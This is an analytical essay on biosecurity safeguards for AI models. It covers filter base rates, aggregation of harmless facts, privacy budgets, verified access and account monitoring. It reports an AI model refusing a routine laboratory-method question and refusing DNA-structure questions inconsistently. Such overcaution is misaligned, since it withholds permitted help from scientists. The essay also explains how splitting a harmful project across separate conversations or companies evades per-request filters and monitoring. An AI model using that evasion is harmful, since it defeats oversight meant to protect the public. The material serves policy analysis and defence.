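Complaints continued after the update. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), by the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, describes a question that Quick, a molecular biologist, wrote about how an established laboratory method works. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer it on biosecurity grounds, but the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered it. Quick graded the answers, giving the best two open-weight models 85% and Opus 5 75%. The example shows that a refusal can lose a developer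 a customer without keeping the information from anyone, though one question graded by the person who wrote it can't establish which model is better.

Constantinides also complained that the filters were inconsistent. In one week, an Opus model refused a question about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. A scientist can plan around a strict rule if it is predictable, but unexpected refusals can interrupt a long task. According to a message from Opus 5.5 that Constantinides quotes, Anthropic's explanation is that a more capable model has stronger safeguards, which sometimes flag work close to biology research.

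### A filter for a billion users

Suppose that an AI service has a billion users and that one in a million, or 1,000 people, is malicious. Its filter flags 99% of malicious users and 0.1% of everyone else. The filter then flags 990 malicious users and misses ten, but it also flags about a million innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is malicious.

These invented figures are generous to the filter, yet the result would still be useless as evidence against any particular person. The filter might be good enough for blocking answers, but far too inaccurate for banning people. If the service only gives flagged users a weaker answer, and this costs each innocent user $2 in lost time, the total cost is about $2 million, or roughly $2,000 for each malicious user it catches. That would be cheap if even a few of them were capable of serious harm. If the service bans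 everyone it flags, and losing an account costs an innocent person $500, the total is about $500 million, or $505,000 for each malicious user.

Even blocking does more harm than the average suggests, because some users are wrongly flagged more often than others. If five million of the billion users work in biology or study it, and all the mistaken flags fall on them, the filter wrongly flags one in five of them, while the other 995 million users never notice it.

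Having people review every flag would be slow. At five minutes each, a million flags would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for around 50 people. Each reviewer would see a malicious user about once every two working weeks. After hundreds of innocent cases in a row, a reviewer might well approve the next one without much thought.

A second automatic check would help, which is one reason to use two stages, as OpenAI does. Suppose the second check continues to flag 95% of the malicious users and clears 99% of the innocent ones. About 940 malicious users and 10,000 innocent ones remain, so one flag in 12 is correct, and one person could review them all in about half a year. But this assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both react to the same technical vocabulary, the second will clear far fewer of the innocent users the first one flagged.

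Waiting for several flags before banning anyone has a similar weakness. Repeated flags can rule out bad luck, but they can't separate an attacker from a scientist who works on a sensitive subject every day. A virologist who triggers the filter on Monday will probably trigger it again on Tuesday, for the same reason. Requiring three flags would ban about 970 malicious users and one innocent one only if the filter's mistakes were random.

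The example also shows why Anthropic's 85% reduction is hard to judge. Malicious users are so rare that nearly all the requests Fable had been rerouting must have been innocent. The number of rerouted requests could therefore fall by 85% whether the new classifier caught every malicious request or missed most of them. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally reacted to harmful and dual-use content, but did not publish the share it missed.

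### Human review and account action

When an account crosses OpenAI's threshold for biological or chemical risk, the company examines it more closely with automated tools, and a person reviews some cases. OpenAI may then monitor the user more closely, block requests more strictly, or suggest that they apply to its programme for vetted researchers. It suspends or bans accounts in the more worrying cases. It says it may act against dual-use activity when there are signs of malicious intent or when requests escalate towards something harmful.

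OpenAI calls action against accounts "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain". An account may also belong to a company whose customers send the requests. If the company labels each customer's requests with an identifier, OpenAI can restrict one person without cutting off everyone else who uses the product.

Reviewers may remain unsure even after a long investigation. Anthropic could not establish whether the scientists behind the research efforts it flagged in 2026 meant any harm, but it still had to decide what to do about their accounts. The Tom's Guide headline, *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, reflected this uncertainty, but Campbell's (2026) headline for the technology site Engadget, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, presented the weapons research as fact. Mistaken public suspicion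 can harm a scientist much more than a question refused in private.

Since the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic has kept all requests to its most capable models, including those from business customers, for 30 days so that it can review them. It says that it logs every time an employee looks at them and, in almost all cases, deletes them after the 30 days. The records help it find attacks spread over many requests and harmless requests that the classifiers wrongly flagged. Companies with confidential research have to accept this if they want to use the models, much as they would have to trust an outsider with their plans if a clearinghouse handled DNA orders.

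## Why harmless answers can add up, and whether they can be rationed

An attack spread over many harmless-looking requests works like the two average salaries that together revealed what a former employee earned. A payroll office that never discloses any one person's pay can still reveal it through totals. If it says that the sales department earns 412,000 in total and 371,000 without Maria, anyone can work out that Maria earns 41,000.

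Privacy researchers often use salaries as an example. *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) describes trying to release an average salary without letting anyone infer what one person earns.

The office could refuse to give a total for any group that adds or removes just one person from an earlier group, but this wouldn't be enough. Suppose Ana and Ben together earn 70,000, Ana and Carla 80,000, and Ben and Carla 90,000. The rule allows all three totals because each group has two people. The totals add up to 240,000, which counts everyone twice, so the three people together earn 120,000. Subtracting Ana and Ben's 70,000 shows that Carla earns 50,000. The office can prevent this only by keeping every earlier answer and working out what the answers reveal together.

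Keeping a record of what has been released fails when some of the pieces come from elsewhere. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that pays for health care and learns from the insurer how many of its staff are receiving prenatal care. If the number goes up on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that the new employee is pregnant. The start date didn't come from the insurer, so the insurer could not have spotted the risk from its own records of what it had released.

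### Making a secret out of public facts

Governments faced this problem long before AI developers did. Classification by compilation means making a collection of facts secret even though each fact is public. FAS's *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter from an early-1990s guide to American secrecy rules, opposes the practice in most cases. Anyone who wants the collection can assemble it from the public parts, so classifying it costs money and makes people take real secrets less seriously.

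The chapter's preferred approach is what it calls the keystone principle, a Department of Energy rule that when a secret is divided into parts, at least one part must stay classified. In an example from 1959 guidance, a single shipping record may reveal very little, but enough of them reveal a factory's total output. Officials must therefore classify enough of the records to stop anyone from working out the total.

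This works only if an official knows in advance what the pieces add up to and still controls a key one. The chapter tells officials to assume that every reader is an expert who knows everything published on the subject. An AI developer that assumed this about its users would often find that the key piece had been in textbooks for decades.

Neither of the payroll office's totals harmed Maria alone, but together they revealed her pay. This contradicts the chapter's further argument that since releasing one unclassified fact does no damage, releasing any number of them does none either, because zeros add up to zero. According to the chapter, someone in such cases must have been wrong to release one of the pieces. Perhaps so, but the office had no more reason to withhold the second total than the first, unless its staff remembered releasing the first.

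The Defense Department thought a collection could occasionally be secret when its parts were not, but it was hard to decide how large the collection had to be. The chapter cites a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret. There was no agreed answer on whether 23 locations would be secret, or 498, or 499. An AI developer trying to decide how many harmless answers are too many would have the same trouble, and answers about biology also differ from one another more than silos do.

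A newspaper reporter tested the idea in court by seeking the readiness ratings of all 168 of the US Army's major combat units. Under an Army regulation, a single unit's rating was unclassified. A district court ordered the Army to release the list, reasoning that different people could get the same information by requesting one rating each. The Army replied that it would have noticed such requests. In 1982 an appeals court sided with the Army, which by then had also classified the individual ratings.

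The chapter's view did not prevail in the long run. According to CRS's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, President Obama signed a new order on classified information on 29 December 2009. The order lets officials classify a compilation that reveals something its separate items do not.

### What two nuclear cases show about open sources

In early 1979 a freelance writer, Howard Morland, wrote an article for the magazine *The Progressive* about how a hydrogen bomb works. The editors asked the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that the article contained secrets and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

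In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the government argued that it could censor even public facts if a writer had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" them into something that threatened immediate and irreparable harm. The defendants said that any diligent person could find the same information. In March 1979, Judge Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin stopped publication, which as far as he knew no American court had ever done in this way.

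Warren found that the article contained some important ideas that nobody had published, so his ruling doesn't settle whether a court would ban an article made entirely of public facts. But he also gave weight to the work of combining public facts. Morland had needed enough expertise to recognise what was relevant and ask the right questions. Warren feared the article would help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, and he thought the time gained could matter a great deal. He didn't think the article would let anyone build one in a basement.

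He also pointed out that only five countries had the bomb 26 years after the first American test, which suggested to him that the information was not so easy to get. This is weak evidence, since he accepted that building a bomb took a large and sophisticated industry, which most countries would have lacked whatever they knew.

The ban ended after other newspapers published the information and the government gave up, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dismissed the case on 1 October. *The Progressive* ran the article in November, six months later than planned. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had urged the two sides to settle, warning that similar cases might arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. It thought recombinant DNA might one day reveal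 means of destruction that nobody should publish.

The American weapons laboratory at Livermore had already tested how far public information could take someone. Its Nth Country Experiment ran from 1964 to 1967, according to records collected by the National Security Archive (2025). Three young physicists with recent doctorates worked on it at various times, trying to design a credible nuclear weapon from unclassified sources alone. Their supervisors communicated with them only in writing, so that facial expressions couldn't give anything away.

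The physicists finished a design after about three years, although the laboratory had expected the project to take one. Nobody built it, but a veteran weapons designer told them afterwards that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The Nuclear Museum notes that two specialists wrote a critique of the design at the time, but heavy redactions make it hard to know how serious their doubts were.

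The result doesn't show that anyone with a library card could have done the same. The same weapons designer doubted that three physicists picked at random would have succeeded, since these ranked in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They could use the laboratory's computers, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the scientists of the 1940s did not. Their design was also far from a weapon. The National Security Archive considers the nuclear material the biggest barrier, which supports controlling physical goods, for example through DNA screening, more than controlling what people can read.

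The Energy Department still withholds the list of public books and papers that the physicists used. Someone who knew which few publications in a whole library mattered would avoid much of the work. Even according to the FAS chapter, officials may classify a compilation when an expert's judgement has added something secret to it. Morland and the physicists supplied that judgement themselves. A language model might supply some of it to people who have none, so open sources are less reassuring than they were in 1967.

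### The privacy budget

The closest mathematical equivalent of the airport's one-litre bag is the privacy budget in differential privacy. Differential privacy is a method of answering questions about a group while limiting what the answers reveal about any member. According to NIST, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used it successfully.

The method adds random errors, called noise, to the answers. A number written ε (epsilon) measures how much an answer can reveal. Take two databases, *x* and *x*′, that are identical except that one of them lacks a particular person's record. A procedure *M* has ε-differential privacy if, for every set *S* of possible answers and every such pair of databases,

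P[*M*(*x*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*x*′) in *S*]

where P means probability and e is about 2.718. When ε is small, the procedure is almost equally likely to give any particular answer whether or not the person's record is there.

The definition limits how much anyone can learn. If an observer has every other record and wants to know whether one person's record is in the database, an answer can raise or lower the observer's odds by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a survey that asks employees whether they feel supported by their manager. The manager sees only a noisy count. If the manager thought there was a 50% chance that a certain employee had answered no, the count can move that estimate only to between 48% and 52%.

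Noise distorts results for large groups much less than for small ones. Suppose a company has 10,000 staff, a payroll of 400 million and a top salary of 100,000. With ε at 0.1, the standard method adds an error of around 1 million to the total, or 0.25%, which hardly matters. The same error would make the sales department's total of 412,000 meaningless.

Each further answer reveals a little more. Steinke gives the basic composition rule, under which *k* answers, each with a privacy loss of at most ε, have a total loss of at most *k*ε. The losses add because each answer can multiply the odds by at most e^ε, so two answers can change them by a factor of at most e^ε × e^ε, which is e^(2ε). The table shows the effect when ε is 0.1 for each answer.

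| Number of answers | Total cost | Most the odds can change | Highest belief for someone who starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 50 | 5 | 148 times | 99.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 22,000 times | 99.995% |

Fifty answers therefore raise the bound from about 1.1 to about 148. Someone who first put the chance at 0.1% could end up putting it at 13%.

These are upper limits, and the actual loss is usually much smaller. In Steinke's worst case, all 50 random errors have to fall on the same side, which has less than one chance in a quadrillion. Statisticians willing to ignore very unlikely events can use tighter formulas. With a failure probability of about one in a million, one such formula lowers the total privacy loss from the 50 answers from 5 to about 4.2, and the factor from 148 to about 70.

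An organisation can use composition to ration answers. It sets a limit on total privacy loss, deducts the loss from each answer and stops answering when nothing is left. To give 50 answers with a total privacy loss of 0.1, the company with the 400 million payroll would have to add 50 times as much noise to each, an error of about 12.5%. LinkedIn has designed such a budget for analysts who study what its members read. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (2020) sets it at about 3,000 results per analyst, high enough that more than 93% of analysts would never notice the limit.

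Separate budgets are vulnerable to people who work together. Suppose ten colleagues each have a budget of 1, enough for ten answers at 0.1. Each person's answers alone can change the odds by a factor of at most 2.7. If they pool their answers, their budgets add up to 10 and the limit rises to 22,000. *Cookie Monster* (2024), a design for measuring the effects of online advertising, has the same problem. If several companies collude, its guarantee weakens to the sum of their budgets, and in some circumstances to twice that.

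A single budget for everyone would remove the advantage of pooling. But Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Big Bird* that hostile users could use up the budget and leave nothing for anyone else. Their solution ties use of the budget to real people's visits and purchases, so an attacker gains little by setting up fake websites. A draft standard for web browsers includes this solution. The same approach wouldn't help much with questions about biology, because real students would exhaust a shared budget even without an attacker.

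### Why scientific answers are hard to ration

Adding noise works for a payroll because a slightly wrong total is still useful, but it doesn't work for scientific facts. Water boils at 100°C at sea level, and a system that answered 93 or 108 would mislead a cook as readily as someone with bad intentions, without keeping anything private. Either of them could also look up the right figure.

Differential privacy is also designed to protect individual records while letting general findings through. If a study finds that smoking causes lung disease, an insurer will think worse of a smoker's health, whether or not that smoker took part. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) counts this as a breach only if the insurer's conclusions would have been different without that person's data. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes a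 similar comparison, between what someone concludes about a person and what statistics alone would have suggested. An AI developer worried about weapons has no individual record to protect and would want to withhold certain general findings.

Rationing also needs a unit. The organisation that adds the noise knows ε exactly, and the limit holds whatever the observer already knows. But there is no agreed measure of how much an answer about biology contributes to harm, and any such measure would depend on the person asking. A paragraph that is useless to a beginner might give an expert the last piece of information they need, and it might become useful to the beginner after they learn something else.

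A developer could count questions instead of measuring harm, which would be closer to the airport rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone may ask 100 biology questions a month. A student who needs to ask 300 while revising for an exam gets cut off in the second week. Someone with a harmful project asks 60 careful questions over three months and never reaches the limit. A larger bottle tends to be more dangerous than a smaller one, but there is no reason to think that people who ask more questions about biology are more dangerous than people who ask fewer.

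Even with a good unit, rationing would be difficult because people keep what they learn. A passenger's allowance can start afresh with each flight because the liquids from earlier flights are not in today's bag. The advertising designs give each week of a device's records its own budget, which makes sense because each week brings new data. The facts of chemistry don't change from month to month, so old answers stay useful. If a developer renewed a user's budget every month, a patient user would have twelve budgets' worth of answers by the end of the year.

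A payroll office can ration what it reveals because only it has the figures. Scientific knowledge is also in libraries, on websites and in other companies' models, so a limit on what one developer's models reveal doesn't cover these sources. Answers also don't have to pass through a single point, as liquids do at the aircraft door. People can pool them from anywhere, over any length of time, and copy them freely.

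### Judging one answer at a time

Most filters on AI models decide whether a particular request or answer is acceptable. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued that such a filter can't guarantee safety, however accurate it is, because a person can assemble a forbidden whole from permitted parts if they know how the parts fit together. When each part is requested in a separate conversation, the filter can't detect how the person will use it, so it can judge every part correctly and still fail to keep the whole from them.

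Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, turned this into a calculation much like basic composition. They measure leakage by how much a set of answers increases someone's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question. If no single answer can leak more than ε on average, then *k* answers leak at most *k*ε, plus an extra amount that depends on how the answers are related. (This ε measures information about a forbidden subject and is not the ε of differential privacy.)

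The extra amount can be the largest part of the leakage. Neither of the payroll office's totals reveals much about Maria's pay on its own, so ε is close to zero for each, and nearly all the leakage comes from the relation between them. Glukhov and colleagues show that the extra amount disappears under certain conditions, for instance when the answers are related only through the forbidden one. The two totals don't meet that condition because both include the pay of everyone else in the department.

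Glukhov and colleagues also describe a defence that guarantees a limit on leakage by withholding answers at random. Suppose a developer will accept one unit of leakage over 50 answers, or 0.02 per answer, and the most revealing single answer would leak 0.5. The system could answer at most one question in 25, so honest users would lose at least 96% of the benefit wherever the developer applied this defence. More generally, they prove that under any system with such a guarantee, honest users can learn only a little when what they want to know overlaps closely with what an attacker wants to know.

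Experiments on AI models confirm that harmless answers can add up in practice as well as in theory.

The argument assumes that a person can start separate conversations that the filter does not connect, and that they know which parts to ask for and how those fit together. The 2023 paper accepts that people will not always know this. A model that will print any letter of the alphabet can't help someone spell out a secret document unless they already know what it says. The paper concludes that the practical risk has to be judged case by case. The calculation in the 2024 paper also needs a list of forbidden questions and some assumption about what attackers already believe, and a developer may have neither.

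One could reply that few safety measures come with a guarantee. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind aims to show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low", which is a much easier standard to meet. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) illustrates how a developer might argue this. It simulates how users' chances of success grow as they keep trying, and checks that the total risk stays below a threshold. The simulation makes some generous assumptions, including that people would not try more often after someone published a way around the safeguards.

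Glukhov and colleagues accept that filters can make misuse harder. How much harder depends on what happens after a refusal, as it does with confiscated bottles and refused DNA orders. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a harmful project needs 30 answers and that a filter refuses one in ten requests at random. The chance of getting all 30 answers without a refusal is 0.9 to the thirtieth power, or about 4%. If a refusal has no consequences, though, the person will need about 33 requests instead of 30. If the first refusal leads to an investigation that ends the project, the same filter stops about 96% of such projects.

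Requests that look harmless will trigger the filter much less often than that. If it refuses one in 200 of them, 86% of the projects will finish without a refusal, and even a very strict investigator would never learn of them. Catching those projects would require looking at each user's requests together, which would reduce users' privacy.

Delaying a result can be worthwhile even when it can't be prevented. Judge Warren thought so, and the FAS chapter describes making an adversary spend its own time and money as an ordinary reason for secrecy. Officials of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, used 15 person-years of effort as a guideline when they considered what to declassify. The Nth Country design took about three person-years, so by that standard it was hardly worth protecting, yet the government still keeps it secret. Refusing to answer a question that a trained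 biologist could look up in an afternoon delays that biologist by an afternoon. Someone without the training might need months, or might never find or understand the answer.

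## Checking who is asking: account monitoring and verified access

Neither request for the two payroll totals that together reveal Maria's pay looks suspicious by itself. A clerk who knows that one colleague asked for both has reason to be careful, but can probably relax after learning that the colleague is preparing the annual accounts. AI developers have started to collect both kinds of information about people who ask about biology and chemistry. They monitor the questions from each account over time, and they offer verified access, giving fuller answers only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked.

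### Wybitul's proposal

A model judging a borderline question usually has only the user's own words to go on, and anyone can claim to work on vaccines. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) argues that developers should rely on evidence that is harder to fake, such as an identity document, a position at a research institution or a government certificate. The model would refuse borderline questions by default and answer them for people who supplied this evidence.

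A developer would first ask specialists to sort sensitive knowledge into categories. Existing safety rules mostly classify whole organisms or compounds, so the specialists would have to split these into smaller pieces of know-how and judge how often people use each piece for harmless or harmful ends. Wybitul points to the Chemical Weapons Convention as a sign that this can work, because its lists cover precursors as well as finished agents. But know-how will probably be harder to sort, because it lacks the definite structure that lets a list name a chemical. Wybitul accepts that some harmful projects may consist entirely of knowledge that legitimate researchers can't do without.

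Each category then gets its own check. In Wybitul's example, basic knowledge about pathogens stays open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require proof of identity, and some questions about viral proteins require a biosafety certificate. Outside bodies would do most of the checking. Commercial services already verify identity documents for about $2 a person, and governments already certify people to work with dangerous pathogens. Requiring proof of identity may deter some people and gives investigators a record to follow, though it doesn't show that someone has good intentions.

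While the model writes an answer, a classifier works out which category the answer belongs to, and the system looks up whether the user has passed the check for that category. If not, the system can refuse and tell the user which check to complete. When the classifier is unsure, the system can log the answer and review it before the user sees it.

Wybitul proposes this as a remedy for the combination problem as well. Someone who spreads a harmful request over many borderline questions would need a real credential, not just careful wording, to get them answered. The remedy would not cover questions in the open category, which would still need no credential.

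Nobody has tested how well a classifier could sort answers into such categories. A developer could avoid the problem by training a separate model for each level of access, but might then have to maintain dozens of models. Wybitul suggests a single model with its specialised knowledge concentrated in separate modules, which would run only for authorised users. An attacker who stopped a module from running would gain nothing, because the model would then lack that knowledge. This is still only a theory, so the practical choice for now is an ordinary classifier outside the model, although it is sometimes less capable than the model it checks.

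Whether the scheme is worthwhile depends on what the developer did before. Suppose 100,000 people have questions in some category, ten of them are malicious, and the check lets through 80% of the legitimate users and one malicious user. If the developer used to refuse everyone, the check gives about 80,000 legitimate users and one malicious user access to answers. If the developer used to answer everyone, the check blocks nine malicious users and about 20,000 legitimate ones.

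Wybitul calls the first change a strict improvement because legitimate users gain an option and developers can make the checks rigorous enough to deter nearly all adversaries. This slightly overstates the benefit, since any adversary who passes the checks gets answers that nobody could get before. Wybitul is more cautious about the second change and suggests trying it on some users first.

To estimate the burden, Wybitul searched the topics of a million anonymised conversations with Claude for words connected with pathogens. The search matched 0.85% of the conversations, so even a crude system that demanded verification for every match would affect fewer than one conversation in 100. But a similar search for biology of any kind matched 2.98%, so on these figures the same system would interrupt more than a quarter of conversations about biology. The true share about pathogens may be smaller,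 because the search words were broad and included terms from genetics and neuroscience.

### What the companies require and what they unlock

OpenAI and Anthropic both run verified access programmes, but they vet organisations, whereas Wybitul's simplest check was designed for individuals. An organisation that wants fuller access to OpenAI's main models for biology must prove its identity, show that the applicant is authorised to act for it, and describe research that fits its mission. The approved uses in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* include vaccine development, public health, regulatory work and supervised teaching. OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time and can suspend access without a refund.

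OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* allows more detailed answers on dual-use subjects for select institutions that already have a service agreement. OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weapons or other acute risks and continues to monitor these customers for abuse.

OpenAI also has a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, for biology, drug discovery and medicine. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the company offered it to qualified American business customers in April and to eligible organisations worldwide from 11 September. Organisations must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved staff in a secure environment.

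Restricting access to Rosalind alone would not hold back much knowledge. GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's general models, matched or beat it on five of the 11 kinds of research task in a benchmark. Limits on what the general models may answer therefore matter more than limits on who may use the specialised one.

Another programme is meant to give an advantage to people who defend against outbreaks. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announces access for vetted partners building new tools for this work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments*, OpenAI covers the access costs and supports developers working on early warning, diagnostics and vaccines.

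The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that Anthropic promised access for vetted researchers in August. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, organisations can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2, through the company's Life Sciences Verification Program.

Anthropic's own test results give some idea of how much Fable's extra restrictions reduce its performance. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The gap of 0.7 percentage points is tiny, but it is an average across science in general. For protein design, where the safeguards should matter far more, Anthropic reports a score for Mythos (85.1%) but not for Fable.

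In describing its programmes, neither company says how many organisations have applied, how many it turned away, or how often it later withdrew access, so outsiders can't tell whether the checks are strict or merely slow. The programmes are also designed around the life sciences. A chemist developing medicines should fit in easily, but OpenAI's approved uses don't obviously cover one who works on pigments or pesticides.

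### What monitoring an account adds

A check at the start can't reveal what a customer does afterwards, and most users never go through one. Monitoring is meant to cover both gaps. A filter applied to a single request doesn't use the context around it. Monitoring the whole conversation can reveal that the questions are heading towards something harmful, and monitoring the whole account can connect conversations held on different days.

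The account also holds evidence that isn't in the questions. McPhillips reported that in the five biology cases Anthropic published in September 2026, users had bypassed regional blocks and tried to disguise the purpose of their research. Similar questions from a scientist who hid nothing would have looked less worrying.

How much less can be worked out with invented numbers. Suppose one in 1,000 people doing a certain kind of dual-use research is malicious. Half of the malicious ones hide their location, and so do 5% of the others, perhaps because they live in a country where the service isn't available. Hiding is then ten times as common among malicious users, so it multiplies the odds by ten:

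odds after the evidence = odds before × (share of malicious users who hide / share of innocent users who hide)

If a user hides, the chance that they are malicious rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 100. That is a good reason to look more closely at the user, but not to accuse them.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes what its investigators do next. They get leads from automated tools, the company's enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. They then examine what the user was doing and how, try to identify the user where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, and use the findings to improve the safeguards. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, also lets the company start by warning users it suspects of a violation, or by slowing or limiting their access, rather than banning them.

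The September cases, which ran from December 2025 to August 2026, were not limited to biology. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, they involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos. The stronger safeguards may have put people off, but misusers also had little time to try Fable, which came out only in June 2026.

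### What developers keep

Monitoring across an account requires stored conversations. Anthropic's rule of storing conversations with its most capable models for 30 days changed little for ordinary subscribers, whose conversations it already stored, but it affected businesses that had arranged for the company to store nothing. Anthropic says it keeps these businesses' data for longer only if its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires it, and that staff cannot alter the log of their access. A 30-day record is more useful for investigating current activity than for reconstructing a long project. By comparison, the new American policy requires approved DNA suppliers to keep their records for at least eight years.

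Wybitul warns that linking real names to questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. A list of which scientists asked about which pathogens would interest a foreign intelligence service, and a company's questions might show a competitor what it is developing. Wybitul suggests using logging tools like Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use Claude while protecting their privacy. Such a tool can show that a worrying kind of request has become more common, but somebody still has to identify the account before the AI company can act on it.

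Anthropic plans a different remedy for large customers, which it had not yet released in November. Conversations would stay on the customer's own systems and automated safety checks would run there, so Anthropic would not have to store the conversations. This would protect trade secrets from an outsider, but it would also leave the evidence with the organisation that employs any suspect.

Anthropic uses an outside firm, Persona, for identity checks. Persona collects and holds the user's identity document and selfie, which keeps passports off Anthropic's systems. Anthropic still decides how the data is used and how long it is kept, and its *Identity verification* says that contracts limit its partners to using the data for verification and fraud prevention.

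### When developers tell the authorities

The EU's precursor rules require shops to report suspicious purchases, but Anthropic decides for itself whether to report suspected misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which is a weak threshold. OpenAI requires verified customers to tell it within 24 hours about any suspected misuse of their access, but the same terms don't require OpenAI to inform the police.

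The physician Gounder (2026) objects in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic blocked the biology cases voluntarily and that no legal safeguards exist for such situations. A company could apparently choose not to look for such cases, or not to tell anyone about them.

An AI developer may have weeks of questions and answers to report, while a shopkeeper sees one purchase and perhaps exchanges a few words with the customer. But the shopkeeper is selling something that can go into a bomb, and the developer only has evidence of what someone wanted to know. EU sellers of drug precursors seem to report far too little. A legal duty to report might well lead AI developers to report too much, since a company threatened with fines would report anyone it had doubts about. Malicious users are so rare that most of the people the police then visited would be scientists doing their jobs.

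A duty to report could still be useful if it covered only cases a person had investigated. Anthropic's five cases would presumably meet that standard. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* notes that Anthropic banned the accounts involved, but a ban ends only the person's use of Claude. The authorities can find out whether a suspect has a laboratory or has ordered anything, and an AI company usually can't.

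### Researchers without an institution

In its terms, OpenAI asks an organisation to confirm that it has internal controls, including a channel for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person in charge of insider threats. A pharmaceutical company already has these, but a two-person start-up or a small university laboratory in a poor country may not. An independent researcher has no organisation to apply through.

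Students can get access through a supervisor. OpenAI accepts supervised education as a purpose, and a separate Anthropic plan, which offers scientists subscriptions and credits, works similarly. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* limits that plan to principal investigators (the scientists who lead research groups) and their equivalents at academic and non-profit institutions, who can then add the other members of their laboratories. Neither arrangement covers a student revising at home without a supervisor.

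Documents are another obstacle. Anthropic's identity check rejects student cards, employee badges, temporary paper documents and identity cards stored on a phone. These exclusions make forgery harder, but they will mostly affect young people and people whose governments are slow to issue permanent cards. Biosafety certificates, which Wybitul would require for the riskiest categories, aren't available everywhere either. Wybitul suggests that developers work with regional authorities and approve people manually in the meantime. That would be fairer but slow, and a reviewer in California may know little about a laboratory in Kampala. DNA suppliers have already had this problem with African researchers who use personal email addresses.

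Governments can further limit who gets access. Anthropic had to temporarily withdraw an earlier model, Mythos 5, and restored access for a set of American organisations only after the US government approved.

People who are denied access to one model can often use another. In the test on bede.im, Claude Opus 5.5 refused, but an open-weight model from DeepSeek gave one of the two best answers in under four minutes for five cents. Such alternatives make exclusion less serious for honest researchers, at least on questions that open-weight models can answer well, but they also make the checks less effective.

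### Insiders with valid credentials

Verification works best against an anonymous beginner, who has no laboratory and no employer to vouch for them. It does much less to stop a trained scientist who decides to cause harm. Anthropic's published biology cases involved working scientists, some of whom might have passed an identity check or even an institutional one. DNA suppliers have the same difficulty with customers from reputable institutions.

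A credential can even make such a person more dangerous, because the system will then give them fuller answers. This is the main reason to withhold the most dangerous answers from everyone and to keep monitoring verified users, as OpenAI does.

OpenAI's terms also make the customer responsible for how its access is used. The institution must monitor its own staff, and must pay if a third party wins damages because someone used its access in breach of the terms. Colleagues may notice warning signs that no AI company could see, such as a grudge or unexplained work at night. But an institution that reports a rogue employee may lose its access and embarrass itself, so it has a reason to keep quiet, even though the contract requires it to report. OpenAI hasn't published any evidence of how well institutions carry out these controls.

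### Users of several companies

Each developer can monitor only its own accounts. A ban at one company doesn't apply at another, and someone who divides a series of questions between them may not show a detectable pattern at either. Verified identity helps within a single company, because a banned person can't simply open another account under the same name. It wouldn't stop a group whose members each have their own credentials.

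Developers could share what they know about malicious users. Anthropic has done so in individual cases, and it publishes regular reports on malicious users' methods, which other companies can use to look for the same behaviour. Sharing methods doesn't reveal anyone's identity, so it can't help a company recognise a new customer whom a competitor has just banned.

A shared list of banned users would stop someone banned by one company from switching to another, but it would also make wrongful bans much more harmful. If five companies each wrongly banned one legitimate virologist in 1,000, and their errors were unrelated, about five virologists in 1,000 would lose access to one service. A shared list would cut those same five off from all the services, possibly because of an unproven suspicion. Such a list would need an appeals process and a standard of evidence for adding names.

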